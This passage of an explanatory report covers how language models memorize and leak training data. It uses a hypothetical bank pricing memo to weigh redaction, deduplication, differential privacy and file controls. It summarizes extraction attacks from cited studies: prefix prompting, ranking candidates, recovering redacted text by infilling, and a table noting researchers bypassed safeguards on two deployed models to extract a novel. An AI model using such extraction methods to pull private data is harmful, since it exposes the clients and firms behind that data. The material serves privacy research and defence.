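| 1 (the model's top guess) | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 (last) | 0 |

Each additional bit of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. If the model had learned nothing about the secret number, its rank would be random and its exposure would average about 1.4 bits.

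The maximum exposure depends on how many values are possible. If the bank sets its margins in quarter-point steps up to 10 points, there are only 40 possible margins and the maximum is 5.3 bits. An exposure of 5.3 bits would mean that the model's top guess is the bank's real margin, even though the figure is much lower than 29.9.

Counterfactual memorization compares models that differ in their training data. Researchers train many models on random parts of a dataset, so that some include a particular document and some don't. They then subtract the average performance of the models trained without the document from that of the models trained with it:

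memorization of *x* = (average performance on *x* with *x* in training) − (average performance on *x* without it)

Suppose that models trained on the pricing memo give the right recovery rate on frozen stock in 40 percent of attempts, and models trained without it do so in 3 percent. The memo then accounts for the 37-point difference. If both groups explain equally well why it is risky to depend on one customer, the memo's effect on that part is zero, because the models learned the same lesson from other documents. This comparison would separate the bank's secrets from common lending knowledge, but it takes many training runs, which would be extremely expensive for a frontier model.

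### Repetition, size and context

In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) further trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on European Court of Human Rights cases, Enron emails and online reviews of health providers. To measure how much personal information the models leaked, they had each one generate about four million tokens and counted the personal details that matched the training data.

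A model with 124 million weights recovered 9 percent of the details in the court cases, and one with 774 million recovered 23 percent. On the emails, the share rose only from 6 to 7 percent. Larger models therefore recover more, but how much more seems to depend on the text. About 30 percent of the details that the largest model produced from the court cases were real, and a reader without the training data would find it hard to tell which.

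The models leaked details in proportion to how often those details appeared in the data, so a detail that appeared twice leaked about twice as often as one that appeared once. Other researchers found that leakage rose more steeply with repetition, but they studied whole passages in models trained from scratch.

A model can also leak text that appears only once in its training data. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested 1,000 such passages. They generated 20 candidate endings for each and picked the most likely. With the best settings, they recovered the exact ending in 51 percent of cases. The passages came from a benchmark for a contest in extracting training data, so the rate for ordinary text is probably much lower.

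A longer prompt from the original document generally makes extraction easier, so a former colleague with part of the pricing memo would have a better chance than a stranger of recovering the rest. A shortlist makes the attack easier still, because the model only has to rate the right candidate as more likely than the others. On the court cases, the largest model Lukas and colleagues tested this way picked the right personal detail out of 100 candidates 70 percent of the time. A rival lender could try the same with a list of 64 distributors.

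### Imitating the analyst's answer

Post-training datasets are much smaller, and the model may go through each document several times. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) point out in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* that when a model learns by imitating answers, training normally corrects only its errors on the answer. The model therefore learns secrets in the analyst's memo directly, while secrets in the manager's request affect it only indirectly.

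Researchers wrote medical and legal conversations involving invented people, trained a model with seven billion weights on them, and then tried to recover details about each person. Given only a person's name, they had the right email address among their best 50 guesses for 16 percent of people, and among their best five for only 5 percent. Their best 50 guesses included the right birth date for only 0.2 percent of people. Attackers who knew more about a person generally did better. The attack used the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services hide.

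What a model retains also depends on how the developer trains it. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra numbers. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA with a typical setting trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, trained GPT-2 models on recent scientific papers with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, then used plagiarism software to check 1,000 generated texts from each. After full fine-tuning with 20 copies of each paper, the rate of paraphrased copying exceeded 50 percent. With LoRA, copying stayed near zero regardless of model size or the number of copies.

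Savine's thesis is less reassuring. It used LoRA to train Meta's Llama 2 on medical reports about the side effects of drugs, then gave the model the first half of a passage and checked how much of the second half it reproduced. The model memorized more as the number of trainable weights increased, although the effect levelled off. The studies probably differ because Wang and Li didn't give their models any of the training text to continue. LoRA may therefore make a model unlikely to repeat a memo unprompted, but somebody who already has half of the memo may still be able to extract the rest. AI developers rarely publish which training method they use on work samples.

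Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, studied OLMo 2, whose developers have published all its training data, including 939,000 examples of answers to imitate. They generated a million texts from the model and compared them with these examples. Few matched almost word for word, but at least ten times as many matched in meaning. For instance, the model reproduced a multiple-choice maths question with the same sum, correct answer and explanation, and changed only the wrong options. This text scored 0.70 on a word-by-word comparison, below the usual cutoff of 0.9, but 0.99 on a comparison of meaning.

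Matching by meaning probably counts some coincidences as matches, because maths questions resemble one another. But a near-copy of the pricing memo with only the borrower's details changed would be as useful to a rival as an exact copy. The team also trained a new model on data extracted from the original, and it did about as well as the original on most of eight benchmarks. The extracted data therefore contained much of the skill that the developers had trained into the original. The extraction method does not work directly on closed models such as ChatGPT.

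### Learning from rewards

A developer may instead use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for meeting a marking scheme based on the memo. A model can still memorise text this way, although the method looks safer because the model never has to imitate the analyst's text. Barbero and colleagues found that a model trained on maths problems with reinforcement learning repeated some of them word for word. Training had made the model about a million times more likely to produce some of the problems. This surprised the researchers, because reinforcement learning does not directly reward repeating the question.

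Rewards can also teach a model content that appears in no document. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that when training rewards a model's false answer, the model memorizes it and generally retains it as training continues. A model might well retain a true but secret answer in the same way. If the marking scheme gives a point for refusing to lend against frozen stock, the model could learn the bank's lesson without being trained on any sentence from the memo.

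Later training can also make it easier to extract data a model has already memorized. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) asked three models for the email addresses of 200 Enron employees, excluding addresses that followed an obvious pattern from the name. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on 1,052 factual questions that contained no personal data, and asked for the addresses again.

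| Model | Weights | Addresses recovered before | Addresses recovered after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 5.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 15.5% | 37.0% |

The models never produced any of the 100 invented addresses that the researchers used as a check, so the increase was not lucky guessing. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to list Enron addresses, 82 percent of the addresses it gave were real, both before and after the extra training. Its general knowledge scores and refusal rate barely changed, so ordinary pre-release checks would not reveal the problem. However, the study covers one type of data from a famous public archive, and the results may differ for a memo that appears only in post-training data.

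### Why drafts repeat the same secret

The contents of a Handshake case are repeated many times between the first request and the final version. Redaction tends to remove some of the repeated items and leave others in every copy.

Suppose ten files, including the drafts, the final memo and the emails that quote it, each contain Brindle's name and the warning about frozen stock once. If the analyst catches each copy of the name 95 percent of the time, half a copy remains on average. If the analyst does not recognise the warning as a secret, all ten copies remain, and three passes through the data would train the model on the warning 30 times. If leakage is proportional to repetition, as Lukas and colleagues found for personal details, the warning would leak about ten times as often as if the analyst had sold only the final memo.

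Secrets that nobody recognises therefore appear most often in the training data. Nicknames and initials cause the same problem, because an analyst who overlooks "BFF" in the first draft will probably overlook it in later drafts.

Developers often remove duplicate documents from their training data, but drafts are rarely exact duplicates. Barbero and colleagues found that problems present in several versions seemed more likely to be memorized. Software could detect near-duplicates and keep only one, but this would discard the changes between drafts, which are part of what the buyer is paying for. A developer could still limit how often training uses each case, though the model would then learn somewhat less from the revisions.

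### Training with and without redaction

Redaction reduces what a model can leak, since a model cannot memorize a name that never appears in its training data. Lukas and colleagues measured the effect by training the same GPT-2 model separately on the original court cases and on copies in which software had masked personal details.

| Test on the court cases | Original text | Masked text |
|---|---|---|
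| Personal details recovered from generated text | 23% | 0% |
| Masked details correctly restored from their context | 18% | 0% |
| Right detail picked from 100 candidates | 70% | 1% |
| Training sentences told apart from others (0.5 is guessing) | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The zeros overstate how well redaction works, because the researchers used the same software to mask the details and to look for leaks. A name that the software missed would stay in the training data, and the model might reproduce it, but the software would probably miss it there too. The researchers acknowledge this, and cite tests in which such software found between 77 and 93 percent of sensitive items. The result shows that models do not leak details that redaction has removed, but it is weak evidence about details that redaction missed.

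The last row shows that someone with a copy of a sentence could often tell whether the model had trained on it, even after masking. The bank could use this to check whether its memo was in a training set. However, Al Sahili and colleagues cite research in which such tests did much worse on models that had gone through their data only once.

Masking also made the model slightly worse at predicting new text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, rose from 14 to 16. Lukas and colleagues also tested differential privacy, which adds noise during training.

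Later studies have tested attackers who have a redacted copy of a document. *R.R* (2025) concludes from such an attack that redacted training data is not safe. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) tested diffusion language models, which can fill a gap anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. They trained the models on 10,000 Enron emails. An attacker with a redacted copy of the emails recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as much personal information as one who had only the beginning of each passage. From one of the models, the attacker recovered 40.5 percent of the email addresses.

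These attacks work only if the model was trained on the missing details. With work samples it usually wasn't, because the contributor redacts the file before the developer receives it. But if two former colleagues sell the same memo and only one removes Brindle's name, the model may learn the name from the unredacted copy. An attacker who finds the redacted one in a published test set could then use the model to recover the name.

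Partial redaction may also change the risk for the details that remain. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) found that removing some personal details from training data could cause a model to memorize others, and that adding details increased memorization of other details by as much as 7.5 times. It also found that a model could begin to reproduce text from early in its training after it was trained on similar-looking text later. Removing 95 percent of the names therefore probably removes most of the risk, but not necessarily exactly 95 percent of it.

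### What has come out of deployed models

Most of these experiments used small or open models, but researchers have also extracted long passages from commercial ones. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four deployed models on 13 books, as they report in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered this much of the text:

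| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The table gives results from single runs with different settings, so it can't be used to rank the models by how much they leak. Most attempts on the 11 books still under copyright recovered 10 percent of the text or less, even though the researchers had mainly chosen books that another model was known to have memorized heavily. All four models date from 2025. Later models have more capacity to memorize and may also have better safeguards, so it is hard to say whether the risk has risen or fallen.

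In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues trained three commercial-scale models on novels and then had them expand summaries of passages from other copyrighted books. They reported that the models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a book. Cooper's September 2026 paper argues against reading too much into this study.

Cooper raises two main objections to the study by Liu and colleagues. The study counted any match of five words or more, which can easily happen by chance. The summaries also supplied names, events and sometimes phrases from the passages, so a capable model could have recreated short stretches without having memorized them. In 24 of the 243 results, the study reported that the model had memorized 20 to 51 percent of a book, although no single output matched its passage for more than 20 words. The study did not test books published after the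 models' training, which would have shown how many matches were coincidences.

These objections seem right about the headline percentages, but they don't undermine all of the findings. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of up to about 460 words, are genuine extraction, and that further training can bring out text a model memorized earlier. Cooper cites New York Times articles that other researchers recovered from ChatGPT this way. Such experiments can show that a model has memorized a particular passage, but they cannot measure how much it has memorized in total, and a failed attempt does not prove that a document was absent from the training data.

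A bank memo is much harder to extract from a model than a famous novel. The internet contains many copies of Harry Potter and many quotations from it, and the developer may have trained on a large number of them. Anybody who wants the text can look up the opening lines, prompt the model with them, and compare the output with a printed copy. A rival bank does not know how the pricing memo begins, and if the model produces a plausible lending formula, the rival can't easily tell whether it is real.

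Other factors could raise the risk. The memo may be used in post-training, where each document has more influence, and it may appear in ten versions instead of one. An attacker may also need only one correct margin, not the whole text. No published study seems to have planted secrets in realistic office files and tried to extract them from a frontier model. A developer could do this cheaply by adding a few invented memos to its normal training and measuring their exposure afterwards.

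### The same words, the same fact or the same skill

Information a model retains from a memo can appear in its output in three forms, and redaction affects each one differently. The examples below assume that the developer trained on the pricing memo.

| What comes out | Example | How to detect it | What removing names and figures does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same words | The model repeats the warning about frozen stock in full | The 50-token test, if the passage is long enough | The names and figures cannot come out, but the rest of the warning can |
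| The same fact in other words | The model says that lenders have recovered under a third of their money on frozen food without temperature records | Exposure for a single figure, or a comparison of meanings | The recovery rate cannot come out, but the reason for the loss can |
| The same skill | The model asks for temperature records whenever somebody proposes a loan against frozen food | Comparison with a model trained without the memo | Very little |

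Developers can block some exact repetition with a filter that compares the model's output with its training documents, but such filters work less well on paraphrases. In Wang and Li's experiment with full fine-tuning, paraphrased copying became common as the number of copies grew, and a filter that looked only for identical wording would have missed much of it.

A leaked skill would be the hardest leak for the bank to prove. If a hundred other memos also warn about temperature records, the model would probably ask for those records whether or not it had trained on this memo, and the bank would have lost little. The bank has a stronger complaint if the model copies a rule peculiar to the bank, such as adding exactly 0.25 for every ten points by which the largest customer exceeds 20 percent of sales. One such match could still be a coincidence, since quarter-point steps are common in lending.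 Testing this would require training a second model without the memo, which only the developer could do.

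## Protections that do not depend on redaction

Removing a pricing method from a memo usually destroys what the buyer is paying for, and nobody outside the developer can check what a model has retained. Other protections therefore do not rely on editing the text. A vendor can avoid using the real file or get its owner's permission. A developer can limit what the model retains from training, and both can limit who has access to the file.

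### Recreating the work

The simplest way to protect Brindle is to leave it out. The analyst can write a credit memo about an invented distributor instead, as OpenAI's instructions allowed. A thief or grader who reads that memo learns nothing about any client, unless the invented figures are lightly altered real ones. The bank is less safe, because an analyst writing from habit may still price the loan in the bank's own steps of 0.25. The vendor could not detect this, since it has no original memo for comparison and the new one contains no real name to flag.

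A team can recreate a whole workplace. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes 33 simulated projects in investment banking, consulting and law that Mercor built to test AI agents. Mercor gave each team of professionals roles such as partner or analyst, with one person playing the customer, and asked them to deliver a project from scratch in five to ten days. The teams sent emails, did research and revised spreadsheets and slides, producing an average of 166 files per project. Mercor then published everything. Twenty-two of the projects involve only fictional organisations, so publishing them exposes no client. Nine put real companies into fictional scenarios, and a reader could mistake an invented event for a real one.

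The 256 experts included former employees of Morgan Stanley, Citigroup and McKinsey. Because the scenarios were "inspired by projects from their professional work", they probably contain some of those employers' methods. A team has one advantage over a lone analyst, because a colleague from another bank may ask where an odd rule came from, but by then the colleague has learned the rule. Mercor also had other experts redo 96 of the tasks, which showed whether the tasks were solvable and the marking was fair, but not whose methods the files contained.

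OpenAI's own test of office work is closer to redaction. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) contains 1,320 tasks based on professionals' actual work. The names of private individuals are fictitious, and OpenAI removed details that could identify the expert from the 220 tasks it published. It also left out tasks that depend on personal data, proprietary software or extensive tacit knowledge. Leaving out those tasks avoids much of the danger because it excludes much of the know-how, but removing the expert's identity does little to protect the expert's former employer.

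Simulation is expensive. If a team of five earned $100 an hour each, five to ten eight-hour days would cost $20,000 to $40,000. For 166 files, that is roughly $120 to $240 each, compared with at most $20 at Handshake. Developers may accept the difference because they want places for agents to practise. Futurism's *Whale Fall* cites a report that Anthropic was considering spending $1 billion in a year on simulated workplaces.

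It is unknown whether simulated files teach a model as well as real ones. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) relays the magazine's finding that no company has released a test comparing them. Simulations also seem unlikely to produce the lessons people learn from real losses. The bank learned not to lend against frozen stock because two loans went bad, which can't happen in a ten-day exercise with no real money. Somebody has to bring that lesson from a real job, or make one up and risk teaching the model something false.

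### Asking the owner

A former employee usually cannot license the bank's memo, but the bank can, for instance through Mercor's service for companies. This removes the breach of confidence and leaves the decision to people who can look up the bank's policies and ask which formulas it keeps secret. But Mercor pays according to the volume and depth of the data and the number of tools connected, which gives the bank a reason to include more.

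Many companies with valuable methods would refuse to share them. In *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*, Foody used Goldman Sachs as an example of a firm that may not want models to automate its business. He said this is why labs need contractors who used to work at such companies.

Owners who agree to sell their data are often closing down. SimpleClosure, which helps startups wind up, has handled more than 150 sales of code or workplace data, according to Newsroom America. Companies that are being bought also get offers. Eight days after the software startup Warmly announced its sale to HubSpot, Mercor offered it up to $300,000 for its chats, files and meeting transcripts, as 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) reported. Warmly's founder declined. A company in liquidation has less reason to decline, because its creditors want money and its methods will no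 longer earn it anything, but the sale could still harm its clients and former staff.

The sale of Spirit Airlines' records shows how much protection people named in such records can get. Spirit stopped flying in May 2026, and in August Google won an auction for its business data with a $10 million bid. The data includes about 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages, as well as payroll records, board papers and materials from lenders, but not customer profiles. Google told Fortune (2026) that it would receive no personal information. The flight attendants' union objected after learning of the auction from a bankruptcy filing, according to CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction*.

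The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* explains what the August agreement meant by "de-identified". Google would pay for the work, and could choose the firm and comment on the process. The firm had to keep the records linked, so a reader could follow one pseudonymous employee from an email to a payroll record. Those links make the archive useful for training agents, but they also make people easier to identify.

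The union then won better terms. Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, reports that Google agreed to exclude medical, disciplinary and identity records, to accept a review by an assessor chosen with the union, and not to re-identify anyone. The union withdrew its objection, and the judge approved the sale on November 17. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a privacy company, told Smalley that copies of such data get licensed or breached, and that someone always finds a way to connect the details. The concessions Smalley lists all concern employees, but the lender materials and merger papers may contain other companies' secrets.

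If the bank licensed its loan files, Brindle would be in the position of Spirit's staff, but without a union or a public filing to alert it. Brindle would still rely on redaction, and buyers know what they lose through redaction. During the auction, Mercor offered $5.2 million for the cleaned data and then $7 million if it could take the raw data and anonymize it itself. Some of the increase may be ordinary bidding, but it suggests Mercor valued seeing the originals.

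### Removing duplicates

Repetition makes a passage easier to extract, so developers commonly remove repeated text before training. To find exact copies, software computes a short fingerprint of each document and discards any whose fingerprint matches an earlier one. To find near-copies, it splits each document into overlapping runs of words and keeps only one of any two documents that share more than a set proportion of those runs.

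This comparison can fail when copies of a document use different surrogates. Suppose two former colleagues sell the same 100-word memo, which names the client in four places, well apart, and each uses a different false name. The memo contains 96 runs of five words, and each name changes five of them, so the two versions share 76 of 116 distinct runs, or 66 percent. Software that discards documents above 80 percent overlap would keep both, with the same pricing rule in each. It would also miss a warning that the analyst pasted into ten otherwise different emails, unless it compared passages as well as whole files.

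Removing duplicates costs little apart from the lost revisions, and it does nothing for a secret that appears once.

### A mathematical limit on each document

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition. Let *D* and *D′* be two training sets that differ in one record, *M* the training procedure and *S* any set of possible results. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every *S*,

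Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Adding or removing the record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, plus a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more protection. At ε = 2 the factor is about 7.4. If a rival could guess the bank's margin one time in 40 using a model trained without the memo, training on the memo could raise that chance to at most about 18 percent. The chance of guessing a nine-digit account number could rise from one in a billion to about seven in a billion. The limit holds however many questions the rival asks, because nothing done with the model afterward can weaken it without further access to the training data.

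To do this, the developer calculates how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, adds the changes together and then adds random noise. The model still learns what many examples have in common, but the noise hides most of what it would learn from any single one. In principle, this is close to what an ideal redactor would do with the bank's memo.

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, entirely in this way. It is very small by current standards. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports ε of at most 2 and δ of about one in ten billion for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The table compares its scores with those of a model of the same size that Google trained in the ordinary way, and with those of OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019. The last row comes from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which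 measured the accuracy of statements the models generated.

| Test (score in percent) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, ordinary training | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Recalling facts (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Accuracy of generated statements about science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

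Google concluded that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Privacy does not account for the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe. But no buyer of work samples would accept a loss of that size in a leading model.

A developer could apply the method only in post-training, when it would use the work samples. Google warns that this leaves the earlier training data unprotected, but that matters less to the bank if its memo is used only in post-training. The small number of work samples is a harder problem. Google spread its noise over about 518,000 sequences in each training step. The same noise spread over 1,000 memos would be about 500 times as large relative to what the model learns from each memo.

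The evidence from small models is mixed. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) describes further training of GPT-2 on clinical notes. Ordinary training lowered perplexity on the notes it used from about 52 to 7.7, making them much more predictable than unseen notes. Differential privacy almost eliminated that difference, but perplexity fell only to between 27 and 33, and the models learned less about clinical notes in general as well as keeping less of each note. The study also found that private training lowered accuracy on medical question answering, though most of that loss came from training on the medical text, with or without differential privacy.

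### What counts as one record

The guarantee covers one unit, and the developer decides what a unit is. If the unit is a document and a secret appears in *k* documents, the guarantee for the secret weakens to *k* times ε. For example, ε = 2 for one document becomes ε = 100 for a secret that appears in all 50 documents of a case. The table shows the highest chance of a correct guess under the guarantee. It ignores δ, which also grows with *k* and weakens the limit further.

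| Documents containing the secret | Total ε | Nine-digit account number (1 in a billion by luck) | Margin (1 in 40 by luck) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 in a billion | 18% |
| 2 | 4 | 55 in a billion | No limit |
| 5 | 10 | 1 in 45,000 | No limit |
| 10 | 20 | 49% | No limit |
| 50 | 100 | No limit | No limit |

These are worst cases, and a real model may leak far less. But the guarantee stops protecting a secret with few possible values at the second copy, and it stops protecting even the account number soon after the tenth.

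VaultGemma has the same weakness. Some documents appeared in its training mixture up to seven times, and Google counts each copy separately, so the limit for text in those documents could be as high as ε = 14. Google found no memorized passages when it tested about a million samples. Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that this test probably missed the sequences most likely to be memorized. In the court-case experiments by Lukas and colleagues, a model trained with differential privacy for each sentence still leaked about 3 percent of the personal details.

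*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) recommends protecting everything from one user as a single unit, or a larger group where possible, but warns that very large units make the guarantee much harder to achieve. For work samples, the unit would have to be at least the whole case, and ideally everything that came from the bank. A vendor knows which files came from one contributor but may not know that two contributors worked for the same bank, particularly if both removed its name, so good redaction can make the guarantee harder to apply.

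A developer's statement that it trains "with differential privacy" therefore reveals little by itself about what is protected. The guarantee in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), which covers training by rewards, protects a single prompt and weakens for a person who contributes several. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) protects only the record of which of two answers a person preferred. If the bank's memo were one of the answers, the guarantee would not cover its text.

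### Limits around the file and the model

Deleting files sooner reduces what a thief can take. If a vendor receives files at a steady rate and keeps each for 30 days instead of two years, an intruder finds about one twenty-fourth as many files. An intruder who stays for a week, as Mercor's did, also gets that week's uploads. But the developer can't train on a deleted file again or investigate a later complaint about it.

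The vendor can limit who reads each file, for example by keeping a grader who works for a lender away from loan files. It can also log who opens each document. This doesn't stop a reader from remembering the bank's formula, but if the formula leaks, the log narrows down who could have leaked it.

It is hard to choose how long a match must be before an output filter blocks it. A 50-token threshold lets through the pricing memo's 16-word rule about large customers, while a ten-word threshold would catch the rule but also block standard legal clauses and stock phrases. The filter also needs a record of the protected passages to compare outputs against, which conflicts with short retention unless the developer keeps fingerprints of the passages instead of the text. The filter works only when the developer runs the model, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

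Planted markers detect leaks without preventing them. A vendor could add an invented phone number to each file, using a different number for each recipient. If one of the numbers later turned up on a criminal forum, the vendor would know whose copy had leaked. A developer can also plant invented secrets in its training data and measure their exposure, but it learns the risk only for secrets that look like the planted ones. To learn anything about a whole case, it would have to plant each secret several times, in drafts and emails. It would learn little from a planted number about the risk to a pricing rule that the model had learned to paraphrase.

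If a model does learn a secret, its removal is hard to verify. The proper standard for comparison is a model trained without the file. A developer could produce one by repeating only the post-training stage, which takes less computation than training from scratch but still a lot for a single complaint. Quicker methods adjust the finished model's weights until it stops producing the text. Failing to extract the secret afterwards is only weak evidence that it is gone, and the model may also have learned it from a paraphrase in another contributor's file. Anyone with both the old and new versions of the model could also compare them and find what the developer tried to remove.

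### Using these measures with redaction

Redaction and differential privacy compensate fairly well for each other's weaknesses. A per-document privacy guarantee is weakest for Brindle's name, which appears in every file of a case, but a search finds most copies of a name. The guarantee is strongest for a figure that appears in only one email, which the analyst may miss. Neither method protects the frozen-stock warning if it appears in ten drafts and the analyst doesn't recognise it. Removing near-duplicate drafts would help. Applying the guarantee to the whole case would help more, but would also reduce the model's quality more.

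Other combinations of protections depend on how the files will be used. For a published test, simulated files are the better choice, because the developer cannot take back what it releases and needs only hundreds of tasks. For training, a developer that wants real files could buy them from the owner, redact them to protect clients and staff, and delete them after use. A bank that sold its files this way would still teach the model its methods, but it would have agreed to this and been paid.

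Public commitments are patchy, and most cover only part of the trade. Mercor has published its simulated projects. It also tells companies that license their data that it logs all access and that no buyer sees the raw files, but it makes those promises for its service to companies, not in its listings for individual contributors. Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy and filtered certain personal information out of its data, but the other Gemma models in its comparison did not have the differential privacy guarantee. No developer appears to have said that it applies differential privacy to work samples it buys. The reported safeguards for the Spirit archive are exclusions, de-identification, an outside review and a promise not to re-identify anyone. Ars Technica's *Flight attendants freaked out* (2026) reports that anyone who buys access from Google would supposedly have to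 follow the same terms.
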